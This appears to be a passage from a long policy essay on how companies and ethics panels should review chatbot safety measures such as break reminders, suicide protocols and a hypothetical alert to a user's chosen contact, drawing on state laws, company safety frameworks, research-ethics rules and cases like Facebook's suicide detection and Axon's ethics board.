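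This is a good case for acting before anyone has proved that chatbots cause the harm, but a much weaker case for any particular remedy. JCOTS says that social media guardrails repeatedly failed to work as intended, and guardrails required by law can fail in the same way. The intervals for reminders look like guesses, since the proposals would presumably agree more closely if a trial had found the right one. The two Virginia bills that JCOTS studied would have required a reminder every 30 minutes, Washington chose an hour for minors and three hours for adults, and JCOTS recommends a break reminder every two hours.

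The main objection to a mandate is that it makes a safety measure hard to test or withdraw. The clearest test of New York's reminder would withhold it from a random half of users, which would break the law there. If reminders make some lonely people lonelier, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear, companies must keep sending them until the legislature changes the law.

California changed its reminder requirement in only eleven months, so statutes can sometimes be revised quickly. But nothing in the new law suggests that a test of the old reminder prompted the change, and Washington had meanwhile adopted its own three-hour interval. A measure can spread to other states before anyone finds out whether it works.

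A legal duty to have some suicide protocol seems easier to defend than a legal duty to send a particular message every three hours, because a company can improve a protocol as it learns but can't change an interval fixed by law. JCOTS proposes a partial remedy, which is to review, after one year, the data that a new law has produced. That would help if the law had required companies to collect data on outcomes, but much less if it had only required them to count referrals.

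### The room that remains

Even New York's required reminder leaves a company some choice of wording. The message must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but the company can say so kindly or add that the user might like to call a friend. Because every version complies, the company can write several and assign them to users at random. This test can show whether a cold reminder hurts users more than a warm one, but not whether reminders are better than no reminders. Washington's law limits how warm the wording can be, because operators must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from contradicting the disclosure.

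"At least every three hours" also leaves some freedom in timing. A company could send the reminder early, at a quiet point in the conversation, so that it doesn't come due in the middle of a crisis. It could also compare hourly reminders with reminders every three hours. If the hourly reminders made people lonelier, that would be some evidence against reminders in general, although the first reminder of the day may have a different effect from the fifth.

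Washington's start date offers another kind of test. A company could survey users about loneliness in late 2026 and again in 2027, both in Washington and in a state without such a law, and calculate

effect = (change in Washington) − (change in the other state)

If the average loneliness score rose by 3 points in Washington and by 1 point in the other state, the estimated effect would be 2 points. This estimate is trustworthy only if scores in the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Washington's suicide protocol takes effect on the same day, so the company would also have to check that its own protocol had stayed the same. The company has to run the first survey before January 1.

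The three laws neither require nor forbid the contact-alert company to alert an adult's chosen contact. But wherever they apply, the company must refer a suicidal user to a crisis service. It can therefore send the alert in addition to showing a hotline number, but not instead of it, and both groups in any trial would have to see the number. Even if the company means to keep children out, Adam's Law requires it to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

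### How companies decide on safeguards

A company's own rules can also bind a panel, at least until the company changes them. The best-known ones were written for a different kind of danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Staff test what a new model can do. If it reaches the "High" level, the company needs sufficient safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level it needs them during development too.

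OpenAI staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, including evidence of how well they withstand attempts to get around them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Outsiders mostly see a summary in the system card, a document the company publishes with a new model.

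Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also deals with catastrophic risks. Version 3, from February 2026, relies on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models and its protections against them, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned improvements. In that version, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. A panel that had relied on the pledge would have lost it without any change in the law.

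In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. Engineers have long written them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. A safety case for training would make the same kind of argument about the training run, because things can go wrong well before a model reaches the public.

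A safety case would suit smaller decisions too. The contact-alert company could put the claim "the alert reduces suicide attempts" at the top and list below it each step by which the alert is supposed to work, with the evidence for that step, so that reviewers could see where evidence is missing. But the quality of a safety case depends on how well reviewers look for its flaws. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it already assumed that the aircraft was safe.

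None of these frameworks was built to judge a contact alert. They are mainly meant to catch too little protection, so a reviewer checking whether a model's safeguards would stop someone from making a weapon has no particular reason to check whether they frighten a lonely user. A measure like the alert normally goes through ordinary product review, and the public learns the result from an announcement.

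Advisory councils on well-being are closer to the subject but have less power. OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. The council advises on what healthy use of AI looks like, and OpenAI has said it remains responsible for its own decisions. Unlike a research ethics committee, the council can't stop what it reviews. OpenAI also doesn't appear to publish the council's advice routinely, so outsiders can't tell when the company has gone against it.

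If the people proposing a measure say they consulted such a council, a panel should ask what the council saw, whether it saw this before the decision, and what it advised, since it may have advised against the measure.

### A test for open questions

A question is open if the company could answer it in at least two ways without breaking a rule that it has no power to change. To apply the test, someone with legal training should work through four points before the panel meets:

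1. Which laws and policies will cover this chatbot, these users and this place on the launch date?
2. Do they require the measure itself, or a goal that several measures could meet?
3. Which of the options under discussion would comply?
4. If only a company policy stands in the way, who can change it?

New York law requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, so the panel doesn't need to debate whether to include the reminder there, but it can choose among many lawful wordings. If the only obstacle to a measure is the company's own policy, the panel can recommend a change to whoever is able to make it. If the panel believes that a legally required measure is hurting people, it can choose the gentlest version that complies, collect evidence of the harm and send it to the legislature.

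## Choosing between clinical and research ethics review

A company needs someone to answer the questions the law leaves open, and medicine offers two kinds of reviewer. A clinical ethics consultant would ask whether a contact alert is good for a particular user, while a research ethics committee would ask whether the company may try the alert on people to learn whether it works. The choice affects whether anyone outside the product team can stop the release, and whether the company learns anything from the release.

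### Where practice ends and research begins

Most American rules on choosing between clinical and research review go back to the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979 (reproduced in the US health department's *Read the Belmont Report*). The report separates practice from research by purpose. Practice aims solely to improve the well-being of a particular patient or client and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge, meaning knowledge that holds beyond the people in the study.

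On this definition, a procedure can be new and untested without being research. A surgeon who departs from the usual technique because it won't work on her patient is still practising medicine. But the commission limited this freedom with two rules. Radically new procedures should be formally researched early on, and committees that oversee medical practice should insist on it. And any activity with an element of research should go through review. The commission's members leaned towards stronger oversight of practice too, but they didn't propose rules for it.

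The contact alert is hard to classify as practice or research. The company wants to help its users, which sounds like practice. The alert might also comfort a worried brother, but that doesn't rule out practice, because the commission counted vaccination as practice even though it protects other people. However, practice also requires a "reasonable expectation of success", and the company is mostly relying on hope, since it has data on only one of the five links between a suicidal message and a prevented attempt. There is also no individual patient. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a later body. A change to a product that millions of strangers use resembles social experimentation at least as much as it resembles surgery, so the Belmont Report gives less guidance here than people who cite it tend to assume.

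The World Medical Association (WMA), which represents national associations of doctors, is stricter about untested treatments. Paragraph 37 of the WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki*, as revised in 2024, allows a doctor to try an unproven intervention on an individual patient if approved options are inadequate or ineffective and the patient can't join a trial. The doctor must first take expert advice, weigh the risks and obtain informed consent. Afterwards, the intervention should be studied for safety and efficacy. Doctors must also share data where appropriate, avoid compromising trials, and never use this route to get around the protections for research participants.

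The condition about trials works differently for safety measures, because a software company can set up a trial itself, while a doctor with a dying patient usually has no power over whether one exists. The only reason users can't join a trial of the contact alert is that the company hasn't started one, so it can't use the absence of a trial as an excuse.

### Emergency use without a trial

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a framework for cases that fall between clinical and research ethics review, called "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions" (MEURI). WHO developed it in 2014 during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when many patients were dying and no treatment had been proven to work. *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version, which has twelve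 criteria.

Five of the criteria concern whether the use is justified. There must be a public health emergency, no satisfactory proven intervention, and no way to start research immediately. The unproven intervention must have scientific support from at least laboratory or animal studies, and using it must not divert resources from care or research that is needed more. The other seven criteria concern how the intervention is used. For example, a health authority and an ethics committee must approve the use, patients must consent, and whoever provides the treatment must monitor the results and share them.

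WHO applied this during the COVID-19 pandemic. It accepted using recovered patients' blood plasma outside trials if trials weren't feasible and safeguards were in place. It did not accept the tuberculosis vaccine BCG as protection against COVID-19, because there was no evidence that it worked and using up local supplies could have left newborns without protection against tuberculosis.

WHO urges caution partly because an unproven treatment becomes difficult or impossible to test once it is in wide use, since few untreated people are left to compare with. This concern applies especially to software, because a company can switch on an alert for every user in an afternoon, while a drug takes months to spread through a health system.

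The contact alert doesn't qualify for MEURI. Mastroleo and colleagues limit the framework to emergencies that a competent authority has declared, and they wrote it mainly for drugs and biological products such as antibodies. They accept that medical devices may raise similar problems but say devices may need their own rules. The company also fails the criterion on research, since it could begin a trial almost as quickly as it could release the alert. The framework's "no pretexts" requirement also forbids using the emergency label to escape ethical oversight or avoid a feasible trial.

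So a company can't rely on the permission, but it would do well to take on the duties that come with it by getting independent approval, telling users what it doesn't know, and recording what happens. It can do this even if it believes people will die while it waits.

The bioethicist G. Owen Schaefer argues in *If it walks like a duck…* (2024) that MEURI is research and that this middle category doesn't exist. Systematically giving people an unproven treatment and collecting data on the results looks a lot like a study. Mastroleo and colleagues classify by primary aim, so the same activity counts as clinical use if its main purpose is to benefit the recipients. That test is workable for a doctor treating a patient but weak for a company, which can describe its main purpose however it likes. Mastroleo and colleagues suggest judging the aim from the written plan, which is better than relying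 on an announcement. If the plan assigns users at random, for example, the activity is research even if the plan says its purpose is to help people.

### What each kind of review does

| | Clinical ethics consultation | Research ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What should we do for this person? | May this study go ahead, and on what terms? |
| Whose interests lead | The patient's | Future people's interests give the study its purpose, but participants' interests limit what researchers may do |
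| Timing | During care, often within a day or two of a request | Before the first participant joins, often over several weeks, with further checks later |
| Force | Usually advice | Binding: researchers can't start without approval |
| Role of consent | The patient accepts or refuses care | People agree to take part in a study, and can leave it |
| What it produces | A recommendation for one case | An approved plan and, eventually, findings that others can use |

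The two traditions also weigh risks differently, because patients can hope to benefit from the risks they take, while research participants may be taking risks for someone else's benefit.

The rows on force and on results matter most when deciding whether to release a safety measure. A company can easily ignore clinical ethics advice when a launch date is close, and it can't use even a good recommendation about one patient to predict what will happen to the next thousand users. But clinical ethics is much faster, and a research committee that meets once a month can't help someone who is in danger tonight.

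### Standard, innovative and experimental use

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose a way for hospitals to sort new AI tools by how much review they need. Their main example is an imagined chatbot, Consent-GPT, that seeks patients' informed consent before surgery.

The hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the tool. Strong proof isn't necessary, but the hospital stops there if the case is very weak or missing. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as training data that leave out some groups of patients. Finally, it assesses the likely harms and benefits, for which Allen and colleagues provide a scoring formula, and puts the tool in one of three tiers.

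| Tier | What puts a tool there | Oversight | Evidence to collect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard use | No risk beyond what current practice already accepts | No approval from a research ethics committee; little human supervision | Monitoring after release | Writing discharge summaries |
| Innovative use | A moderate departure from current practice | Committee approval; people regularly check the output | A comparison with current practice, such as a randomised trial | Judging how urgently emergency patients need care |
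| Experimental use | A significant departure, with more uncertainty and often more serious possible harm | Committee approval; people regularly check the output | An early study of safety and usefulness, such as a non-randomised trial | Choosing embryos for fertility treatment |

In older writing on medical ethics, "innovative practice" means using an unproven treatment mainly to help the person who receives it, and for that reason it often doesn't go through research review. But Allen and colleagues send innovative uses to a research ethics committee. Someone who says a measure is "only innovative, not experimental" may therefore be claiming an exemption that this scheme doesn't give.

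Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between the tiers, so two sensible groups could put the same tool in different tiers. They put discharge summaries in the lowest tier, for example, which is debatable because they list inaccuracies and omissions among the possible harms, and a summary that leaves out a drug allergy could kill someone.

The contact alert clearly isn't standard use. Users already see a hotline number, and the alert adds the risk that another person learns something very private about them. Mastroleo and colleagues define an intervention by how people use a material, not by the material alone, so aspirin for a headache and aspirin to prevent a heart attack are two different interventions. By that definition, using a classifier to message someone's brother is a different intervention from using it to show a hotline number, even if the same software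 does both. A false alarm that sends a message could also harm the user much more than one that only puts a number on her screen.

Choosing between the upper two tiers is harder. The alert looks innovative if users opt in and choose their own contact, and a trained employee reads the conversation before anything is sent. Clinicians already help patients at risk of suicide write down whom they could call in a crisis, so the alert extends a familiar idea. It looks experimental without the human reader, because software alone would determine when to break a user's confidence, and nobody knows how often it would be wrong.

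This uncertainty affects the design of the study but not the choice of reviewer, since both tiers require approval from a research ethics committee. An innovative measure can go straight to a randomised trial, whereas the company would first test an experimental one with perhaps a few hundred volunteers, to see whether notices arrive and whether any contact reacts in a way that endangers the user.

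Allen and colleagues also argue that if experts reasonably disagree about whether the benefits exceed the risks, the hospital should consider going ahead. Experts do disagree about contact alerts. Whiteside is hopeful about OpenAI's version, while Lockman has doubts. The rule seems right for a measure that will go into a supervised trial, because trials settle such disagreements. But a company that adopted the rule without the committee and the trial could justify almost any measure, since it can usually find an expert who supports it.

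The scheme also lets a measure change tiers. If the company replaces the model behind its classifier, the alert may behave differently, and someone should reassess its tier.

### Two newer proposals for reviewing AI studies

Two publications from 2026 discuss what a research ethics committee should ask when it reviews an AI study. Neither is about safety measures, but both make points that apply well to the contact alert.

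*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer surveys in rounds and see the group's results before they try to agree. The 14 experts considered a trial of software that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist present, and they made nine recommendations. Several are standard in good trials, such as comparing the tool with existing care and checking whether it works equally well for different groups.

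The panel's most useful recommendation for safety measures is that trials should assess whether patients can get follow-up care, not just whether the screening is accurate. One expert asked whether researchers may only track how many children with a positive result see an eye doctor, or must make appointments for those who don't. The same question is more urgent in a trial of the contact alert. If the contact hasn't opened the notice after three hours, does an employee try again, call someone else, or record the result and move on? The committee should have a written answer before the first notice goes out.

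The experts split evenly on whether evaluating a clinical AI tool differs significantly from evaluating any other treatment, and they showed only moderate support for a new ethical framework. This is weak support for using existing committees rather than creating a new body for AI. All the experts worked in the United States, and only ten completed the second survey, so agreement among eight people counted as consensus.

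In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a model in which institutional review boards apply more scrutiny the closer a system comes to affecting people's lives. In Stage 1, developers train the system on existing data. In Stage 2, people evaluate its outputs but don't act on them. In Stage 3, the outputs affect real decisions, and review is most demanding.

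The contact-alert company has finished something like Stage 2, because it has compared its classifier with clinicians' labels. Sending even one notice would move it to Stage 3, where Eto and colleagues want four protections. People must be able to contest or override the output, and they should know that AI is involved. The board must see a plan for monitoring, with thresholds for stepping in, and a plan for switching the system off. A user might override the output by cancelling a notice, but the company would have to decide whether someone in danger should be able to do that. Letting her cancel may cause the alert to fail when she needs it most, while preventing it would remove a protection that Eto and colleagues consider essential.

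One of Eto and colleagues' examples resembles the contact alert. A school uses software to predict which students are at risk of suicide, and a counsellor discreetly contacts those it flags. But they set limits on this use. The counsellor can override the software, no intervention is mandatory, and nobody may use the output for reports outside the school. The contact alert is by design a report to an outsider, so a proposer who cites the school example as a precedent should explain why the limit on outside reports doesn't apply. The best answer is probably that the user herself chose the outsider.

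Stage 2 also creates a problem for suicide prevention that the model doesn't solve. To find out how the classifier performs on current conversations, the company would have to run it silently, so it would have flags on people who might be in danger but wouldn't act on those flags. Testing on conversations from several months ago avoids most of this problem. If the company needs live conversations, every flagged user should at least still get the hotline number and any other help the chatbot already offers.

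Eto and colleagues count at least 21 institutions that have adopted or adapted their model. One is the University of Washington, whose IRB says its guidance draws largely on an earlier white paper about the approach and on a framework from another research centre. Adoption doesn't show that the model protects anyone. Eto and colleagues criticise a pilot at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for measuring how easy reviewers found some extra questions rather than whether participants were better protected. Their evidence for their own model has the same weakness, since it consists mainly of adoption figures and feedback from reviewers who felt more confident.

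A company may also worry that a research committee won't understand the technology. Emory IRB (2026) deals with this by bringing in an AI expert when a study needs one. The expert gives focused advice, and the board still makes the decision.

### No patient, no study

Clinical ethics relies on somebody knowing the patient. The consultant can meet her, ask what she wants, and talk to the doctor responsible for her. Employees of a chatbot company know only the user's account, and none of them is the user's doctor. The company also has to set one rule for everyone. An alert may be right for a woman whose brother lives nearby but wrong for a woman whose partner reads her messages, so a consultant who met only one of them could easily give the company advice that is wrong for the other.

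Research ethics is designed for studies with a plan, a list of participants and an end date. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that, in the United States, only projects that meet the legal definition of human subjects research have to go to a review board. The main federal rules also cover only some research, chiefly federally funded studies and studies of products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. A company that funds its own work and wants only to improve its own product will often fall outside these rules.

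A human subject is a living person who receives the intervention under study or whose identifiable data the researchers use. For the contact alert, this definition probably includes the contacts, who get a frightening message and may then have to answer a survey about it. That is an advantage, because product reviewers mostly think about users and could easily forget the contacts.

But the line between research and everything else also creates a perverse incentive. If a company gives the alert to a random half of its users and compares the halves, it appears to be doing research and may need approval. If it gives the alert to everybody and never looks at the results, it needs no approval, even though each user who gets the alert faces the same risks as in the trial and twice as many users get it. Many people seem to share the intuition behind this distinction. In studies that Michelle Meyer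 and colleagues published in 2019, participants often objected to an experiment comparing two policies even when they had no objection to imposing either one on everyone.

A measure that starts as research eventually stops being research. Eto and colleagues describe the institution's own governance bodies taking over all responsibility from the review board at the end of Stage 3. A hospital usually has such bodies, but a company may not, and responsibility for the tool may then go back to the team that proposed it.

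### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook's suicide prevention program shows how a safety measure can reach a huge number of people without clinical or research ethics review. In March 2017, the company began testing software in the United States that looked for posts likely to express suicidal thoughts. The software considered both the post and the replies, since a friend who writes "Are you ok?" has often noticed a warning sign. In November, Facebook announced that it would extend the program to most of the world, but not to the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. Users couldn't opt out of the program. Trained employees read the flagged posts and could show the user sources of help or ask the local emergency services to check on them. Facebook reported more than 100 of these checks in one month, and a year later Mark Zuckerberg put the total at about 3,500 people.

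Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, criticised the program in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019. They questioned whether a company should run what amounted to a public health program without the consent, outside scrutiny and published results that people expect in medicine. The legal scholar Mason Marks added that a police visit can itself do harm, for instance if it ends in violence or a forced hospital stay. Nobody outside the company could tell how many of the people visited had been in danger.

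Facebook replied that this was a safety feature. The company said that it had worked with suicide prevention organisations for more than ten years and that employees, not software, decided whether to call for help. It argued that a few minutes can save a life. When reporters asked why users couldn't opt out, a spokesperson answered that the purpose was users' safety and that they could dismiss any offer of help. Several employees published an article in 2018 on the ethical choices behind the program, such as how to balance privacy against safety.

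The company was probably right that it had no legal duty to go to a review board, since it wasn't obviously trying to produce generalisable knowledge. It did consider ethics, but the people who did so also built the program and had no power independent of the company to stop it. The figure of 3,500 doesn't show whether anyone was better off, and neither do the counts of referrals that some states now require.

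Facebook also missed an unusually good chance to test the program. It was already expanding from country to country, so it could have randomized the order of regions within each country and compared emergency visits or deaths between regions that had the software and regions still waiting for it. If the company couldn't have launched everywhere at once, this wouldn't have delayed the program for anyone. A research ethics committee would very likely have suggested a similar design, in line with the Belmont Report's advice on radically new procedures.

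The contact alert is milder in that users choose to switch it on and it notifies a friend instead of the police. But it is more intrusive in that people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post for their friends to read.

### A routing rule

Someone other than the proposer should decide which route a measure takes. Universities often leave this decision to the review board's office for the same reason, since researchers in a hurry are poor judges of whether their own project needs approval. That person can go through four rules in order and stop at the first one that fits:

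1. If the question is what to do for one particular person now, ask for a clinical ethics consultation.
2. If the company will compare groups of people, or study them to learn whether the measure works, go to a research ethics committee before the first person is affected.
3. If the measure is unproven and adds a risk that people don't already face, turn the release into a study and take it to the committee.
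4. Otherwise, use ordinary product review and monitor the results.

The contact alert goes to the research committee under the second rule if the company already plans a comparison, and under the third if it doesn't. The longer instruction that made clinical models more cautious would also go to the committee, because it added the risk of missed diagnoses. Correcting an out-of-date hotline number falls under the fourth rule, and the company should do it today. A comparison of two polite wordings of a reminder falls under the second rule, but the review needn't take long, because review boards can usually let one or two members handle a minimal-risk study without a full meeting.

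The second and third rules are stricter than American law, so a company would follow them voluntarily. It can hire an independent review board, which examines studies for a fee. The board has real power only if the company promises in advance, preferably in public, to accept a refusal.

Once the alert is running, it will also need clinical ethics. Suppose a user in obvious danger writes that the contact she named last year has started to hit her. Under the approved plan, the employee on duty has to send that contact the notice, which would probably be a mistake. The employee must decide what to do for one person that night, and needs to reach someone with clinical training within minutes. The research committee should check that such a person is on call, and should hear about the case afterwards.

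When people are being hurt and no committee can meet soon enough, the company could start with the smallest group that makes sense, follow the duties in MEURI as far as it can, and set a date within a few weeks for a full review. It should also explain in writing why it couldn't wait. This makes it harder to claim urgency when the real reason is commercial, such as a competitor announcing a similar feature.

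### Signs that a case went the wrong way

Proposers sometimes call a trial "improvement" to avoid review. Real quality improvement usually doesn't need a research committee. For example, a hospital that moves its hand gel closer to the beds and counts infections is improving its own routine with a method that is known to work. The label becomes doubtful when the measure is unproven, when software assigns people to groups at random, or when the team hopes to publish the results. If the proposers called the plan a "study" in early documents and an "optimisation" in later ones without changing it, they probably relabelled it to avoid a long review.

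Another sign is that a test affects people when it is supposed to affect no one. In Stage 2 of the model by Eto and colleagues, nobody may act on the system's outputs. If moderators in a "silent" test have started messaging users the software flags, the company has moved to Stage 3 without telling the board. The moderators may be doing the right thing, but the company still has to tell the board.

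Sometimes each organisation believes that another one is responsible for ethics review. In 2012 Facebook changed what about 689,000 people saw in their feeds, to find out whether emotions spread between users. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study and write it up. Cornell's review board concluded that it didn't have to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to use a board either. When a safety measure involves both a company and a university or hospital, one committee should accept responsibility in writing for the whole project.

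A company can also send a measure to clinical ethics review when it belongs in research review. This has probably happened if the company presents a psychologist's advice about individual patients as approval for a release to millions, or if a "pilot" has no end date and no comparison group. The reverse mistake is to send everything to the research committee. Its members then spend their time reviewing hotline numbers, and product teams learn to avoid anything that looks like a study. For example, a team might drop its user survey so that the release no longer counts as research. Users would still get the same alert, but the company could not find out whether it was hurting them.

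## Choosing the panel

A company that hires an independent review board doesn't pick the members, but it can ask who will read the proposal and what they know about chatbots and suicide. A company or hospital that sets up its own committee picks every member. Either way, it helps to assign each reviewer a particular kind of mistake to catch, because even distinguished reviewers can easily share a blind spot.

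### The mistake each member should catch

Engineers catch mistakes about what the software does. Someone proposing a measure may think, for example, that the classifier reads the whole conversation when it reads only the last few messages. The people who built the contact alert know it best, but they also want it released, so they should answer the panel's questions and leave the vote to an engineer from elsewhere. Shaun Grannis, a professor of family medicine who runs data and analytics at the Regenstrief Institute, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that review boards need AI expertise, whether from a member or a consultant. Before he studies a model in clinical work, he wants to know that it behaves consistently, since generative models often give a different answer each time.

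Clinicians catch mistakes about the harm itself. If a notice says only that a friend may be in danger, the contact has to decide whether to phone, drive over or call the police. Someone who has treated suicidal patients will have a view on which of these tends to go badly.

But clinicians differ more than outsiders might expect. In October 2025, OpenAI published ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists of ChatGPT's answers in serious mental health conversations. The raters agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement must have been luck. If two raters each approved 70% of the answers at random, they would still agree on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

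kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 58%, the ratings would have a kappa between 0.31 and 0.45. The 58% assumes a 70% approval rate, and a different rate would change the result. These clinicians were judging single replies, and there is no obvious reason to expect closer agreement on whether software should message someone's brother. A panel with one clinician therefore learns rather little about what clinicians in general think. A panel should have at least two clinicians, preferably from different kinds of work, and write down where they disagree.

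A statistician notices when a study cannot support its conclusions. Suppose the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the alert affects none of them. At the usual 5% threshold, the company has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect, and the proposer will be tempted to emphasize that result.

The ethicist's job is to spot value judgements that look like facts. If the dossier lists the false alarm rate as "acceptable", she should ask who accepted it. She should also ask whether a user who turned the alert on in January, while they were well, has agreed to a notice that they beg the company not to send in June.

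A lawyer catches the wrong claims that both proposers and their opponents make about what the law requires or forbids. The panel's lawyer should not have a duty to protect the company, because that duty can make it seem safer not to collect data on harm at all. This rules out the company's own lawyer, even though they know the product.

People with lived experience catch mistakes about what someone in a crisis, or her family, would do. A person who has been suicidal may point out that she would have turned off the alert on her worst day, or learned which words triggered it. A person who has been woken by a call about a relative knows how little he could take in. One member can't cover both kinds of experience. Members should know in advance what the material contains, because reading about suicide for a whole afternoon can be hard on people who have been through it.

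Finally, the panel needs members with no ties to the organisation. Their job is to question what everyone inside takes for granted, such as a supposedly fixed launch date.

### The legal minimum and the ethicist's skills

American law requires much less. Under 45 CFR 46.107, the federal rule on the membership of institutional review boards, a board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with something else. At least one must have no tie to the institution, directly or through immediate family. The board must have enough expertise to review the research it usually receives, and it can invite specialists, who can't vote. A member with a conflicting interest in a study can supply information but can't take part in the review.

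A board can meet these requirements and still know very little about a suicide alert. One person can meet two of them, so a retired teacher can be both the non-scientist and the outsider. A separate rule lets the board meet without its outsider as long as a majority attends, including a non-scientist. The regulation does not require a statistician or a software engineer. If a board regularly reviews research on people who are vulnerable to pressure, it must consider adding someone with experience of working with them, but that person could be a social worker who has never been in their position.

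The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities publishes a list of core competencies for clinical ethics consultants, which include analysing an ethical problem, running a meeting, and listening to people who are upset or in conflict. Consultants also need some knowledge of ethical theory, health law, the clinical setting and the institution's own policies. When a team or committee does the consulting, its members can cover the list between them.

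Most of this also applies to safety measures. A panel with an engineer, a psychiatrist and a bereaved father needs a chair who can get them to explain themselves to one another. But the list doesn't include knowledge of how software reaches people, so an excellent hospital ethicist may not think to ask what happens to the alert when the company replaces its model.

### What committees that review AI lack

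*Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the most detailed criticism of existing committees. The institute held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private institutions that do AI and data science research, interviewed eight experts, and reviewed earlier studies. It found that committees often lacked both technical knowledge of AI and knowledge of the field where researchers were applying it. Most members were unpaid volunteers with other jobs, and participants described the work as thankless. Several said that reviewers didn't have time to consider the full range of ethical problems.

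Company committees tended to have more staff and money than university committees, and their members came from several departments, such as engineering, legal and operations. But none of the company committees that the institute spoke to included an outside expert or a lay member (someone who doesn't work in the field under review), so employees alone decided what counted as a risk. One company said it had consulted more than 25 outside experts about a biomedical project, so companies could get outside advice when they wanted it. The finding is five years old and covers only companies that were willing to talk, so it may not describe every company committee today.

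The institute recommends members from several disciplines, along with people from groups the research will affect. It adds that these people must feel able to disagree with the professionals in the room. Its example is the SAIL Databank in Wales, where members of the public sit on the panel that reviews requests to use health records. The institute admits that nobody has yet shown how much such members improve decisions. It also suggests considering staff from legal, communications or marketing teams. That seems unwise for a panel judging a safety measure, because marketing staff have an obvious interest in announcing it.

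Researchers and committee members at the University of Oxford were less critical. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a half-day workshop that the university held in March 2024 as part of a review of its own procedures. Participants generally agreed that existing principles and committees were a good basis for reviewing AI. They thought the process lacked speed, quick access to specialists, training for members, and a way to follow projects that change after approval. For instance, a better technique may appear after a committee approves a study but before the study starts.

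The workshop recommended a specialist advisory panel that committees could call on, a register of studies that use or develop AI, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change. Oxford has begun to set up the panel and the register. A company could easily keep a similar register of earlier measures, recording what reviewers worried about and what then happened. This would help a new panel member more than most training courses.

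Some participants also warned against treating every project that involves AI as dangerous. A study that uses AI to turn its findings into artwork doesn't need as much scrutiny as a new diagnostic tool. Safety measures also differ in how much scrutiny they need.

The two groups disagree mainly about who counts as an expert. Oxford's proposed panel would draw on computer science, mathematics, social science, law, philosophy and ethics. Kerasidou and colleagues want patient groups to help write explanations for research participants but don't include them on the panel, perhaps because the workshop participants were researchers and committee members. For the contact alert, the Ada Lovelace Institute has the better case, since the main unknown is how frightened people and their relatives will behave, and no academic, whatever their discipline, can answer that from the dossier.

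### The Axon ethics board

A panel can have suitable members and still lack the power to affect decisions. The best-documented example is from Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board with experts in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Axon promised in writing to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, but the board could only advise.

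The board's advice influenced Axon for several years. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

The board then spent more than a year on a drone that carries a Taser. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against it. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also drew up safeguards. Two of the safeguards listed in the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* are that Axon should never release a drone that fires by itself and that police forces should get legislative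 approval before using the Taser drone.

On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon announced that it had formally begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. Rick Smith, its chief executive, presented such drones as a safety measure, comparing them to the fire sprinklers that schools install. Axon's ethics board had never evaluated this use, as the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* notes. The plan also relied on constant camera surveillance, which the board had warned against for years. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

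Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one member who hadn't opposed it also resigned, presumably because of how Axon had treated the board. According to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Smith said the company was pausing the project to talk to more of the people concerned.

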